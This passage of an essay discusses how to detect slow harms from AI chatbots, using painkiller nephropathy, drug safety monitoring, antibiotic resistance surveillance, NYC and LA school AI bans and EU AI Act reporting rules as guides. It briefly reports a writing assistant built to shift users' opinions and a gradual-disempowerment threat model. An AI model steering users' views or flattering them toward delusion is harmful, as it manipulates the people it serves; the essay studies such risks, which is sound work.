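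Michielsen, Heinemann and colleagues (2009), in *Non-phenacetin analgesics and analgesic nephropathy*, then reviewed the records of the 22 patients who had taken the most, an average of 7.8 kilograms over about 21 years. None had a diagnosis of analgesic nephropathy, and 17 had another clear diagnosis, such as diabetic kidney disease. The cause was unclear in the other five, including one whose records were too thin to decide either way. Nobody had done autopsies or the scans that reveal the disease best. Michielsen and colleagues still concluded that only phenacetin causes the disease, and that doctors should call it "phenacetin nephropathy". Their strongest evidence came from autopsies in Basle, where the disease had almost vanished after phenacetin went off the market, although mixtures with paracetamol remained popular.

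Six painkiller companies, including Boehringer Ingelheim and Roche, had paid for the 2007 study. An independent committee supervised it, and the researchers published their plan in advance. But Heinemann, Graf and van der Woude, who led the study, had all sat on the panel that called for it, as had Michielsen and Mihatsch, who joined the supervising committee. The funding and the overlap don't make the findings wrong, and Roche and Bayer had also helped pay for the Swiss cohort, which produced the most damning evidence against phenacetin. Still, much of the later evidence came from people who had already taken a position.

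*Combined analgesics in (headache) pain therapy* (Straube, Aicher and colleagues, 2011), which defended painkiller mixtures, repeated advice to forget about a relative risk in an observational study unless it is at least 3 or 4. One co-author worked for Boehringer Ingelheim. Caution about small relative risks is reasonable because bias can produce them more easily than large ones. But following the advice as a fixed rule would have meant dismissing the Kaiser study of rofecoxib, whose odds ratio of 1.59 agreed with the randomised trials. The relative risks for most harms from chatbots, if such harms exist, will probably be below 3 as well.

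On the other side, De Broe and Elseviers's *Over-the-counter analgesic use* (2009) still blamed daily use of mixtures over many years, and predicted that the disease would continue as long as shops sold them. The MSD Manual, a medical reference work, still described the question as uncertain in January 2024. The evidence against phenacetin is very strong. Moderate use of the other mixtures seems fairly safe, but nobody has studied enough people who took kilograms of them and never took phenacetin.

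### Lonely before the first message

Li and colleagues describe the same difficulty for AI. If someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the person may have turned to it because they were isolated, or both may be true.

An invented cohort of 10,000 people, in which the chatbot has no effect on anyone, shows how misleading it can be to compare heavy users with everyone else. At the start, 1,000 of the people are lonely. Half of them become heavy chatbot users, compared with 10% of the rest. Later, 40% of the people who were lonely at the start become severely lonely, compared with 5% of the others.

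| Group | People | Later severely lonely | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users, lonely at the start | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| Heavy users, not lonely at the start | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| **All heavy users** | **1,400** | **245** | **17.5%** |
| Light users, lonely at the start | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| Light users, not lonely at the start | 8,100 | 405 | 5% |
| **All light users** | **8,600** | **605** | **7.0%** |

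Heavy users have about 2.5 times the risk of light users, although the chatbot has no effect. With this many people, chance is not a plausible explanation, and a newspaper could report the finding with every number correct.

The investigators could solve the problem in this example by asking everyone about loneliness before they started using the chatbot. They could then compare heavy users with light users among the people who were lonely at the start, and separately among those who were not. The relative risk would be 1 in both comparisons.

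The questions must identify lonely people accurately, however. Suppose a questionnaire identifies only half of the people who are lonely at the start. The other 500 are recorded as not lonely, and among everyone recorded that way, heavy users still have about 2.1 times the risk. Investigators who used this questionnaire would have only partly adjusted for loneliness.

The measurement must also come before the exposure. If investigators first ask about loneliness after a year of heavy use, the chatbot may already have caused some of it, and adjusting for loneliness would hide part of the harm. The survey of Character.AI users had this weakness. For the same reason, van der Woude and colleagues did not adjust for high blood pressure, which can be a step between kidney damage and dialysis.

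### When the problem starts later

Baseline measurement doesn't help if the loneliness begins during the study. Suppose a study follows another 10,000 people, 1,000 of them heavy users, and none are lonely in the first year. In the second year, 50 heavy users and 450 light users start to feel lonely for reasons unconnected with the chatbot. In the third year, 200 of those 450 light users turn to the chatbot for company and become heavy users. By the fourth year, all 500 are severely lonely.

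If the investigators look at use in the fourth year, they find 250 cases among 1,200 heavy users and 250 among 8,800 light users, a relative risk of about 7.3. If they lag the exposure by three years and look at use in the first year, they find 50 cases among 1,000 heavy users and 450 among 9,000 light users. Both rates are 5%, so the relative risk is 1, the correct value.

Choosing the lag is difficult. Heinemann and colleagues thought that kidney disease takes five to ten years to progress to dialysis, so a five-year lag would have been too short for some patients. They considered a ten-year lag but expected it to leave too few painkiller users, because people under 50 would have had little time to take painkillers before the cutoff. A long lag also discards evidence of fast harms. If a chatbot can make someone deluded within weeks, a study that excludes the last year of use would miss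 that harm.

Researchers don't yet know how long loneliness or dependence takes to develop, so they should report results for several lags. If a relative risk of 3 with no lag falls to 1.1 with a one-year lag, reverse causation and a harm that develops quickly are both likely explanations. If the relative risk stays near 3, as it did in Sweden with painkillers, the case for a slow harm is stronger. Neither method accounts for an unmeasured permanent trait, such as shyness, that leads people both to use chatbots and to be lonely.

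### Letting chance decide

Random assignment tends to balance the groups on shyness and everything else that nobody thought to measure. Suppose a company gives a random half of the 10,000 people in the first example a daily limit. Each half contains about 500 lonely people, and in each half about 425 people, or 8.5%, later become severely lonely. The company correctly finds no effect, without having to measure loneliness at the start.

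AI companies can run randomised trials of products already on sale far more cheaply than drug companies can. A drug company must recruit patients, get their doctors' cooperation and supply identical-looking tablets for years. An AI company already has the users and can change a setting on accounts chosen at random. It could limit daily use, turn off memory, make replies less flattering or suggest a break after an hour.

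The analysis must compare the two groups as the company assigned them, including people who did not keep to the limit. Comparing only those who obeyed it would bring back the original problem, because the loneliest people might be the most likely to get around the limit.

Comparing everyone in the two groups makes the effect of heavy use look smaller than it is. Suppose heavy use adds 5 percentage points to a person's risk of severe loneliness, 14% of people are heavy users, and a limit on use stops half of them. The difference between the groups is then only 0.35 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the company would need about 105,000 people in each group. A large company could easily assign 210,000 accounts, but it would struggle to persuade that many people to answer questions about loneliness, and it can't get the answers from its logs. It would need fewer people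 if it recruited only those who already use the chatbot heavily.

People may also switch to another company's chatbot when they reach their limit. If a shop had rationed Bex, its customers could have bought Vincent's instead, and a researcher who looked only at Bex sales would have concluded that cutting down on powders didn't help the kidneys. The researchers therefore have to ask about other chatbots as well.

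A randomised trial of features could also prevent another dispute over which ingredient caused the harm. Australians bought aspirin, phenacetin and caffeine ready mixed, so it was very hard to separate their effects afterwards. A company can vary a chatbot's features separately. Turning memory on or off, using a warm or neutral tone, and offering voice or text gives eight possible versions. If 8,000 people are randomly divided equally among them, researchers can estimate the effect of memory by comparing the 4,000 who have it with the 4,000 who don't, and can use the same 8,000 people to estimate the effects of tone and voice. With more people, they can also check whether memory and warmth are worse together than separately, as aspirin and phenacetin seemed to be in rats.

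Such a trial still compares chatbots only with other chatbots, as Fang and colleagues did. Testing whether using a chatbot at all is harmful requires a control group that doesn't use one.

### Releasing a feature in stages

Companies often release a feature to some users before others. If they choose the first users at random, the users still waiting form a comparison group with almost no extra work. The comparison is much weaker if the first users are volunteers, because people who volunteer to try a new companion feature probably differ from those who don't.

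Slow harms are hard to detect this way because the second group soon catches up. Suppose half the users get a feature in January and the rest in July. Two years after the first release, one group has had it for 24 months and the other for 18. If the harm grows in proportion to the time of use, the difference between the groups is only a quarter of what it would be if the second group had never had the feature. Detecting this smaller difference takes about 16 times as many people.

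A company could instead withhold the feature from a small random group, say 1% of users, for several years. With 100 million users, that is a million people. They would have to do without something their friends had, and the company would have to continue the comparison even once the feature proved popular. If evidence showed that the feature protected people, the company would have to end the comparison early.

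### Comparing people with themselves

Researchers can also compare each person's months of heavy use with their months of light use. A shy person is shy in both, so shyness can't explain a difference. The approach works best for harms that come and go quickly. If someone sleeps badly on nights when they talk to a chatbot until two in the morning, and well on other nights, a few weeks of records could be convincing.

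Comparing users with their own past doesn't account for events that change both use and well-being. After a divorce, someone might talk to a chatbot every night and also feel lonely, and their past well-being wouldn't show how they would have felt without the chatbot. Li and colleagues also note that a user's next message may depend partly on the assistant's previous replies. Use can then cause a change in well-being one month and result from it the next.

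The approach is also poor at detecting damage that lasts. If someone with scarred kidneys had given up powders in March, the scars would still have been there in April, so comparing the two months would not have revealed the harm. Similarly, someone who never learned to write an essay because they relied on a chatbot would write no better in a month without one.

### Stopping and starting again

Investigators learn more from what happens after a person stops using the product if they wait long enough for the person to recover. The National Institutes of Health's *Analgesic-Associated Kidney Disease* reports that the disease may slow or even reverse when patients stop taking the mixtures, and usually gets worse in those who continue. This supports the case against the painkillers, but the patients chose whether to stop, and those who managed to may have been less addicted or less ill to begin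 with.

Random assignment would help here too. A hospital could switch off its colonoscopy software in randomly chosen months and compare doctors' detection rates at the beginning and end of each period without it. If their rates were low at first and then recovered, that would be good evidence of temporary deskilling. That pattern would also help explain why the Polish and Norwegian studies disagreed. Patients would need a safeguard, such as a second doctor watching the video.

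A short pause in use could make a harmful chatbot look helpful. Many of Kincaid-Smith's patients took a powder for a headache that was probably due to caffeine withdrawal. If investigators had taken the powders away for three days, the patients would have had more headaches, and the powders would have looked beneficial. Someone who gives up a companion chatbot may likewise feel miserable for the first week, either because the chatbot was helping or because the person had become dependent on it. Researchers would have to keep measuring for weeks or months to find out which.

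Resuming use of the product is sometimes the most persuasive part of the test. If a person's sleep improves during a month without a chatbot, worsens when they go back to it and improves again after a second break, the changes are unlikely to be a coincidence. It is reasonable to ask a tired student to start using the chatbot again, but it would be indefensible to ask this of someone who has just recovered from a delusion.

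### Whom is it fair to experiment on?

Researchers can often test whether a product causes harm by randomly giving some people a safeguard that might help, such as a usage limit or a less flattering model, while everyone else keeps the ordinary product. Nobody is then exposed to more of the suspected cause than they would have been anyway. By contrast, once doctors suspected what phenacetin did, nobody could ethically have assigned healthy people to take a kilogram of it, and nobody could ethically make a chatbot more flattering to see whether anyone becomes deluded.

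That argument is weaker if a company already has good evidence that a safeguard works, because withholding it from half the users is then hard to justify. The safeguard may also do harm, for example if a limit cuts off someone who is talking about suicide. A trial would need exceptions for emergencies and a committee outside the company with the power to stop the trial. The committee could check the results every week, using sequential limits.

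Consent is harder, because a trial that measures whether a product makes people lonely is research on their health, and they should be able to refuse. Companies routinely test small changes without asking each user, but few people would object to a test of two button colours. Asking for consent can also skew the results, since people who agree to take part may be less vulnerable than those who refuse. One compromise is to ask a large group of users for permission to include them in future trials of safeguards, and then choose at random which of those who agree receive the safeguard in each trial. The results would apply most directly to people willing to take part, but the comparison between the groups would be fair.

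The company also chooses what to test and can withhold unwelcome results. The 2007 painkiller study is a useful model here because its plan was public before the results were known and the researchers answered to an outside committee. An AI trial should have the same protections, preferably with a committee whose members haven't already taken a side. The plan should also name the groups researchers will examine separately, such as teenagers or people with a history of depression. Li and colleagues warn that an average can conceal harm to one group, but that examining groups separately can produce unreliable findings if the study isn't designed for it.

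### How long is long enough?

Four weeks may be enough to detect worse sleep or a change in how people handle an argument, but not a harm that takes years to appear. AI companies can run longer trials at little extra cost, since accounts can simply stay in their assigned groups, but they have hardly used this advantage. A company could keep memory off for a random group for three years and contact its members twice a year, at a small fraction of the cost of a three-year drug trial. The underlying model would change several times, but for both groups, so the comparison would still show the effect of memory across those models.

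The company would have to keep in touch with people who stop using the product, because they may be the ones it harmed or the ones who recovered. Suppose 10% of users become severely lonely whether memory is on or off, but half of the lonely people with memory on delete their accounts and nobody else does. If the researchers count only current users, they will find severe loneliness in about 5% of the group with memory on and 10% of the other, and a feature with no effect will seem to halve the risk.

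Random assignment of individual accounts also assumes that what happens to one person doesn't affect another. If a man with a companion chatbot stops calling his friends, they may become lonelier too, and some of them may be in the comparison group. The difference between the groups would then be smaller than the harm the chatbot had done.

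## Harms that reach people who never used the product

Most drug studies assume that enough people without the exposure exist for comparison, and that one person's exposure doesn't change another person's outcome, which statisticians call "no interference". A Newcastle woman who took headache powders for ten years damaged only her own kidneys, so researchers could compare her with a neighbour who took none. The no-interference assumption fails if chatbot users neglect their friends, because this affects friends who never used a chatbot.

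Suppose half the people in a town of 10,000 use a product, and 10% of the town would suffer a certain harm even if no one used it. The product adds 10 percentage points to each user's risk. The table shows what happens as more of the harm spreads to non-users.

| Added risk for non-users | Risk among users | Risk among non-users | Measured difference | Extra cases in the town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
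| None | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 500 |
| 5 points | 20% | 15% | 5 points | 750 |
| 10 points | 20% | 20% | 0 | 1,000 |

The product does twice as much damage in the last row as in the first, but a study comparing users with non-users detects none of it. Randomly choosing which townspeople use the product wouldn't help, because both groups would still live in the same town.

### Three ways AI could harm non-users

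If law firms give their junior work to AI, a law graduate may fail to find a first job, whether or not they have ever used a chatbot. If the shortage of junior jobs lasts, fewer people will learn the trade by doing its simpler tasks, and some years later there will be fewer experienced lawyers for anyone to hire.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by more than a tenth relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar fall. Rising interest rates in 2022 and technology firms' heavy hiring during the pandemic could also have contributed, but the pattern remained when the researchers compared workers within the same firms. The fall in employment is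 only indirect evidence that fewer young people are learning skills, since some of them will have learned another trade.

By contrast, the Danish study *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found practically no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations. But it compared workers and workplaces that had taken up chatbots with others that hadn't. If employers everywhere had cut junior hiring because they expected AI to do the work, much of the effect would have cancelled out in this comparison, as in the last row of the table.

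A second possible harm is that writing becomes more uniform, which would affect readers, including those who never use AI. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment in which some people wrote a short story alone and others could ask GPT-4 for ideas. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as better on average, but those stories were also more similar to each other. A study that looked only at individual writers would have found the benefit and missed the loss of variety.

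Opinions may converge too. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, with a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant shifted both what people wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. The experiment didn't test whether users pass those opinions on to people who haven't used the assistant. Similar stories from one model in one short task don't prove that a whole culture is becoming more uniform. People use different models for different purposes, and some agreement, for example on how vaccines work, is welcome.

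*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest argument of this kind. It starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do more of this work, each institution has less reason to do what people want. Competition adds to this, because a firm or ministry that insists on slower human judgement may lose to one that doesn't. The institutions also affect one another, for instance when companies that employ few people use their wealth to shape the law. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could permanently lose its influence in this way, without any AI system trying to seize power.

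The evidence that AI could weaken citizens' political influence is mostly historical analogy. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, and many of them give those citizens little say. Norway is a counterexample, although it was a democracy long before it found oil. Pensioners don't work and still have a great deal of political influence, because they vote. People could also use AI to understand and defend their own interests. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured how far it has gone. A cohort study comparing users with non-users couldn't measure it, because citizens who avoid AI live under the same government as everyone else.

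Harms to people who never used the product would be easier to study within a single institution. Li and colleagues suggest that an institution that keeps relying on similar AI recommendations may entrench the same bias across many decisions. They add that the institution's own practices also affect these outcomes, so it is hard to say how much the AI contributed. An applicant rejected by a biased system may never learn that it was involved.

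### How doctors watch for antibiotic resistance

Antibiotics are a familiar example of a medicine that can harm people who never took it. A course of antibiotics kills the vulnerable bacteria in a patient's body and leaves the resistant ones, which multiply and can spread to other people. A woman who hasn't taken an antibiotic in years may then catch a resistant infection in hospital and die of it.

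A scheme like the Yellow Card is badly suited to catching this kind of harm, because a valid report has to name a suspected product and this woman took none. The resistance built up through thousands of other people's prescriptions, and no doctor could say which ones contributed to it.

Public health agencies therefore sample the bacteria, which lets them measure resistance without knowing whether a patient ever took the drug. A hospital laboratory grows bacteria from a patient's blood, exposes them to several antibiotics and records which drugs still stop their growth. The European network EARS-Net gathers these results from laboratories across the continent and calculates the share of each species that is resistant to each drug. It counts only the first sample of a species from each patient in a year, so that one long illness doesn't look like an outbreak. Other agencies record how much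 of each antibiotic a country uses.

The samples aren't perfectly representative, because doctors are more likely to send one to the laboratory when a patient is very ill or the first treatment has failed. This can make resistance look more common than it is. Changes in testing habits can also be mistaken for changes in the bacteria.

Denmark also tests bacteria from farm animals for antibiotic resistance. In 1995 it banned avoparcin, a growth promoter closely related to the hospital antibiotic vancomycin. Aarestrup and colleagues (2001) report that the resistant share of one gut bacterium in chickens fell from 73% in 1995 to 6% in 2000. In pigs it stayed at about 20%, so anyone who looked only at pigs in 1997 might have concluded that avoparcin was harmless. The share in pigs fell only after farmers cut their use of a different antibiotic, tylosin, in 1998 and 1999. The genes for resistance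 to the two drugs were linked, so tylosin had kept both in circulation.

### Sampling skill instead of bacteria

The closest equivalent for AI would be a yearly test of unaided skill, given to a random sample of the whole population, including people who don't use AI. A sample of 10,000 people would estimate, to within about one percentage point, the share who can find the flaw in an argument, for example. Comparing results across years would show whether that share was falling, even if the skill was declining among users and non-users alike.

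The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills already tests reading, arithmetic and problem solving in adults aged 16 to 65. Its second round took place in 31 countries in 2022 and 2023, just as chatbots were arriving, so it is an accidental baseline. But the rounds are about ten years apart, which is far too infrequent, and the survey doesn't cover most professional skills. Reading scores had also fallen in many countries since the first round, before ChatGPT could have had much effect, so a further fall by the next round would not by itself show that AI was responsible.

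It is reasonable to object to testing people without tools they will normally have, since few people mind that they can no longer do long division quickly. It would be sensible to test the same people with and without AI, and to concentrate on skills they need when the system is wrong or unavailable. A fall in the ability to notice a false statement in a contract matters more than a fall in unaided proofreading.

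Other harms need different samples. Each year, examiners could measure how similar pupils' supervised essays are to one another, since a chatbot can't write those essays directly. A benefits office could add a few cases with known errors to those its AI system has assessed and count how many the staff catch. Counting how often staff overrule the system would be ambiguous, because a falling number could mean that the staff have stopped thinking or that the system has improved. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking economic indicators, such as the share of national income going to AI instead of human labour. That would be useful, but income shares change for many reasons and are weak evidence of who makes decisions.

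### Comparing places and dates

Population tests can reveal a change, but investigators still have to find its cause. If the harm spreads within a city but not far beyond it, they can compare whole cities using a method called difference in differences. Suppose the share of pupils who pass an unaided writing test rises from 60% to 62% in a city that bans AI, and falls from 65% to 64% in similar cities that don't. The first city gained 2 percentage points while the others lost 1, so the estimated effect of the ban is a gain of 3 points. Comparing changes instead of levels removes the effect of any permanent difference between the cities, but it assumes that the first city would also have lost a point without the ban.

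Assigning places at random is better still. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied a French scheme that helped young graduates find work. They randomly varied the share of eligible jobseekers offered help, from none to all, across 235 local job markets. This let them compare people who got no help in areas where many others were helped with people in areas where nobody was. Some of the jobs that went to people with help would otherwise have gone to people without it. A large employer could do the same with AI assistants by randomly varying the share of staff in each office who receive one, then testing the staff who don't.

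Exposure to AI still varies a good deal between countries. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts adoption above 50% of the population in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But those countries differ in so many other ways that researchers would struggle to find pairs whose skills or job markets would have followed similar trends without AI. Two cities in one country that suddenly restrict AI look more promising.

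### The school bans in New York and Los Angeles

On 2 September 2026 the two largest American school districts restricted AI. The City of New York's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) announced a one-year moratorium on the use of generative AI by pupils up to 8th grade, when they are about 13. The moratorium covers nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's pupils. Los Angeles barred all of its estimated 378,000 students from using generative AI on district devices, according to Mills Rodrigo's *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026).

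New York's moratorium covers the whole 2026–27 school year, and Gould (2026) reported in *AI wary NYC students say the tech is still sneaking into classrooms* that it was in effect in early October. In April 2027, a coalition of parents, pupils, teachers and experts is due to recommend what should follow it, according to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. Los Angeles adopted its moratorium for the current school year, but Google has complicated it by announcing that schools could no longer use its search engine unless they opted in to AI. The district was reviewing the announcement, as Yu (2026) reported on 9 November in *How will LAUSD respond to Google’s AI mandate?*.

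A researcher could compare these cities' test results with those of other large districts before and after September 2026, though there are several reasons to distrust the result. Each state runs its own tests, so the fairest comparison for New York City would be the rest of New York State, and for Los Angeles the rest of California.

The bans may not reduce AI use much. Los Angeles restricts only district devices, and one educator says in Education Week's *Google has made Gemini broadly available in K-12* (2026) that nearly all of his students can already use Google's chatbot on their phones. AI summaries also appear at the top of ordinary search results. Los Angeles told students not to interact with them, but Klein (2026) points out in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that it is hard to "unsee" an answer. Suppose half of all pupils rely heavily on AI, which lowers their chance of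 passing an unaided test by 10 points. A perfect ban would raise the city's pass rate by 5 points if it undid the damage at once. A ban that stopped only one in five of those pupils from using AI would raise it by 1 point, and a newspaper might report that AI makes little difference to learning.

New York also limited screen use at the same time. Children up to 2nd grade may no longer use a computer or tablet individually in class, and the city recommends at most 30 or 45 minutes a day for older children up to 8th grade. Los Angeles had approved its own screen limits a few months earlier, according to *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2026). As with the Danish pigs, one exposure can hide the effect of removing another. If reading improves, it could be because pupils spent less time with AI or with screens of any kind. New York also switched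 off the AI parts of roughly 38 teaching tools and said it would drop any tool whose AI it couldn't disconnect, so some pupils may have lost useful software along with the chatbot.

Parents and teachers had campaigned for restrictions in both cities, so the cities weren't chosen at random, and parents worried enough to campaign may also limit their children's use at home. The comparison districts are changing too. Seven states passed laws in 2026 on devices and digital tools in schools, while Google was making Gemini available to schools across the country. A difference between New York and another city could therefore come from what the other city did.

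The evidence is weaker than the number of pupils makes it look, because nearly a million children are affected but only two districts made a decision. If a new reading curriculum or a bad flu season moves all of a city's scores together, testing more of its pupils won't average that out. The researcher has to check whether the change is larger than those that happen in big districts in an ordinary year.

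One year is also short for a slow harm. A pupil in 8th grade now was in 4th grade when ChatGPT came out, and may have relied on it for years. A few months without it at school might not make up for what the pupil failed to learn, so the ban could seem useless even if the harm were real. The bans may not last much longer than a year. Both districts blocked ChatGPT within weeks of its release, but by the following August New York had lifted its block and Los Angeles was considering doing the same. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, the main federal test that reports results for both cities, has reading and maths rounds scheduled for early 2026 and 2028, so it would miss the year of the ban.

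A school ban on AI can't reveal the harms that reach everyone. A pupil in Los Angeles who learns to write without AI will still look for a first job in the same market as a pupil from Chicago and read many of the same AI-written articles.

New York could get cleaner evidence from its high schools, where it has approved five trials of AI teaching tools for up to 50,000 students. According to Gould, the trials had not started by early October. Any high school can apply, and the city plans to review applications case by case. If it instead chose randomly among suitable schools, those not chosen would form a fair comparison group, and testing students outside the chosen classes would show whether the effects spread to them. The city says it is still developing its evaluation plan, so there may be time to do this. Exposure would be small, though, because a student who uses the maths tool for the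 permitted 20 minutes a week would use it for only about 12 hours over 36 weeks of school.

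## Legal duties to keep watching after release

In Europe and the United States, a company that sells a medicine must keep reporting evidence of harm for as long as the medicine is on sale, and regulators can order it to pay for new studies. By contrast, New York can choose whether to test its pupils, and an AI company can choose whether to follow its users for years.

### What a drug company owes after approval

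The most urgent duty is to pass on reports. Under the EU's Directive 2001/83, a company that learns of a suspected reaction must report it to a European database within 15 days if it is serious and within 90 days if it isn't. In the United States, the company has 15 days to tell the FDA about a reaction that is both serious and missing from the drug's label. The company must report even if it doesn't believe the drug was to blame. But if no doctor or patient suspects the drug, as happened for decades with headache powders, the company has no report to pass on.

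Periodic safety reports are more useful for slow harm because they are due whether or not anyone has raised a concern. In a European report, the company reviews all the evidence on the drug's benefits and risks and estimates how many people have taken it. Companies normally report every six months for the drug's first two years on sale, every year for the next two, and every three years after that, although regulators can set a different schedule. In the United States, companies report every quarter for three years and then once a year.

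Both schedules suit harms that appear early. Under the European schedule, a company writes six reports in a drug's first four years on sale but only two in the next six, when kidney damage like phenacetin's would start to show. Makers of generic copies and long-established drugs usually don't have to write these reports unless a regulator asks for them.

A company applying to sell a new drug in Europe must submit a risk management plan. The plan lists the drug's known risks, its suspected risks and the "missing information", which often includes the effects of long-term use. For each item, the company explains what it will do to find out more or to protect patients. The FDA requires a comparable plan only for some drugs, such as those whose prescribers need special training.

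Regulators in the United States and Europe can order a safety study of a drug that is already on sale. The FDA has had this power since 2007, but it must first conclude that spontaneous reports and monitoring systems such as Sentinel won't be enough to assess the risk.

Many of these studies are late. Woloshin and colleagues (2017), in *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies*, checked on 614 studies five or six years after the FDA and the companies had agreed on them. Companies had finished just over half and hadn't started about a fifth. Delays aren't always the company's fault, since patients may not want to join a trial of a drug they can already get from their doctor. But any delay adds to the time a slow harm already takes to appear. If a five-year study starts three years late, its results come eight years after it was due to start, and people keep taking the drug in the meantime.

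### Ten thousand recruiters

Suppose 10,000 recruiters use an AI system to sort job applications. Before they had it, they overlooked 10% of the strong candidates in a test. After three years of using it, they overlook 20% without it. Would anyone have to report this if the system works exactly as its maker promised?

Five sets of rules on AI might apply.

| Rules | What must be reported | Deadline | Start date |
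|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | An "incident or malfunctioning" of a high-risk system that leads to one of four kinds of serious harm | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for some large-scale harms | In practice, December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | A serious incident that a model caused or is "reasonably suspected to have caused" | 2 to 15 days | August 2025 (voluntary) |
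| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| California's SB 243 | The number of times a companion chatbot referred users to crisis services | Once a year | First reports due from July 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident involving a frontier model | 72 hours | January 2027 |

None of them would require a report about the recruiters. The EU's AI Act comes closest because it treats recruitment as a high-risk use, along with others such as credit scoring and education.

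### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 3* begins its definition of a serious incident with "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system". The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defines an incident as an unplanned deviation in how the system performs, such as misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, temporary downtime or unexpected behaviour. The recruiters' system has done none of these things, so their loss of skill does not meet the first part of the definition.

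The draft quotes a broader OECD definition, which would fit slow harm better. It covers harm from the "use" of a system as well as from malfunctions, and it includes a "series of events". The Commission wants to align its rules with the OECD's where it can, so it could still move toward this definition.

The incident must also lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Losing a skill isn't on the list. Severe emotional dependence might qualify as serious harm to health, since the draft includes psychological disease that keeps someone from significant life activities. But an ordinary companion chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, so its maker would have no duty to report under Article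 73.

The recruiters' loss of skill could lead indirectly to a report. Suppose the system starts rejecting women, and the recruiters no longer know enough to notice. The draft lists excluding candidates by gender as an example of a reportable breach of rights, so the company would report the discrimination. An investigator might then discover that nobody using the system could do the job without it.

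The requirement to show cause is another obstacle. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, a company must report once it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". Under the draft guidance, this means that the harm would not, or would probably not, have occurred without the incident. If "probably" means more than 50%, many harms that appear only as a higher rate across a group could never qualify. In the APPROVe trial, rofecoxib accounted for about 22 of the 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events among people taking it, or 48%. Each of the 46 patients would therefore probably have had the event anyway. The same is true of any product that less than doubles the risk, however many people it harms.

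The maximum 15-day period for reporting a serious incident starts when the company, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of it. A company that never tests how well its users perform without the system will not learn that their skills have declined, so the period will not start. If the company had to report periodically, it would at least have to disclose that it had not tested for a decline.

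The AI Act does impose a duty that applies even without an incident. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires makers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's lifetime. This resembles drug monitoring, except that the Act defines performance as the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. By that definition, the recruiters' system performs well if it picks good candidates.

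One broader reading of Article 72 is promising. The data must allow the maker to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, which include effective human oversight. Recruiters can't oversee the system effectively if they can no longer recognise a bad recommendation, so a regulator could argue that the maker has to find out whether they still can. The Commission has to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027. Including a regular test with the system off, or with a few planted errors, in the template would do more to detect deskilling than anything now in the Act.

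### Later dates and an exemption for older systems

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has also delayed these duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as recruitment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason was that technical standards were late, and companies could not tell how to comply without them.

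The postponement doesn't cover the monitoring and reporting duties in Articles 72 and 73. As ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows, the Act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026, and the later dates cover only the first three sections of Chapter III, whereas these duties are in Chapter IX. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are postponed, so until December 2027 the duties in practice cover no systems.

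A system already on the market when the rules start is exempt unless its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption covers the oldest systems, which most need monitoring for slow harm because their users have been exposed the longest. A similar rule for medicines would have exempted phenacetin. But AI developers change their products often, so many systems may lose the exemption within a year or two. This will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change of design.

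### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty under the AI Act to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the code's ninth commitment. A company must send a first report within 2 to 15 days, update it every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of its resolution. It must also look for incidents in news stories, research papers and incident databases, and let users and other companies report them. Searching research papers could help with slow harm, because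 a company would find it harder to claim it hadn't heard of a study like the Polish one on colonoscopy.

But the code's reporting duty still applies only when there is an incident. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the triggers as serious disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The report must include the incident's start and end dates, or the best approximations, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The recruiters could be no more precise than "some time in the past three years".

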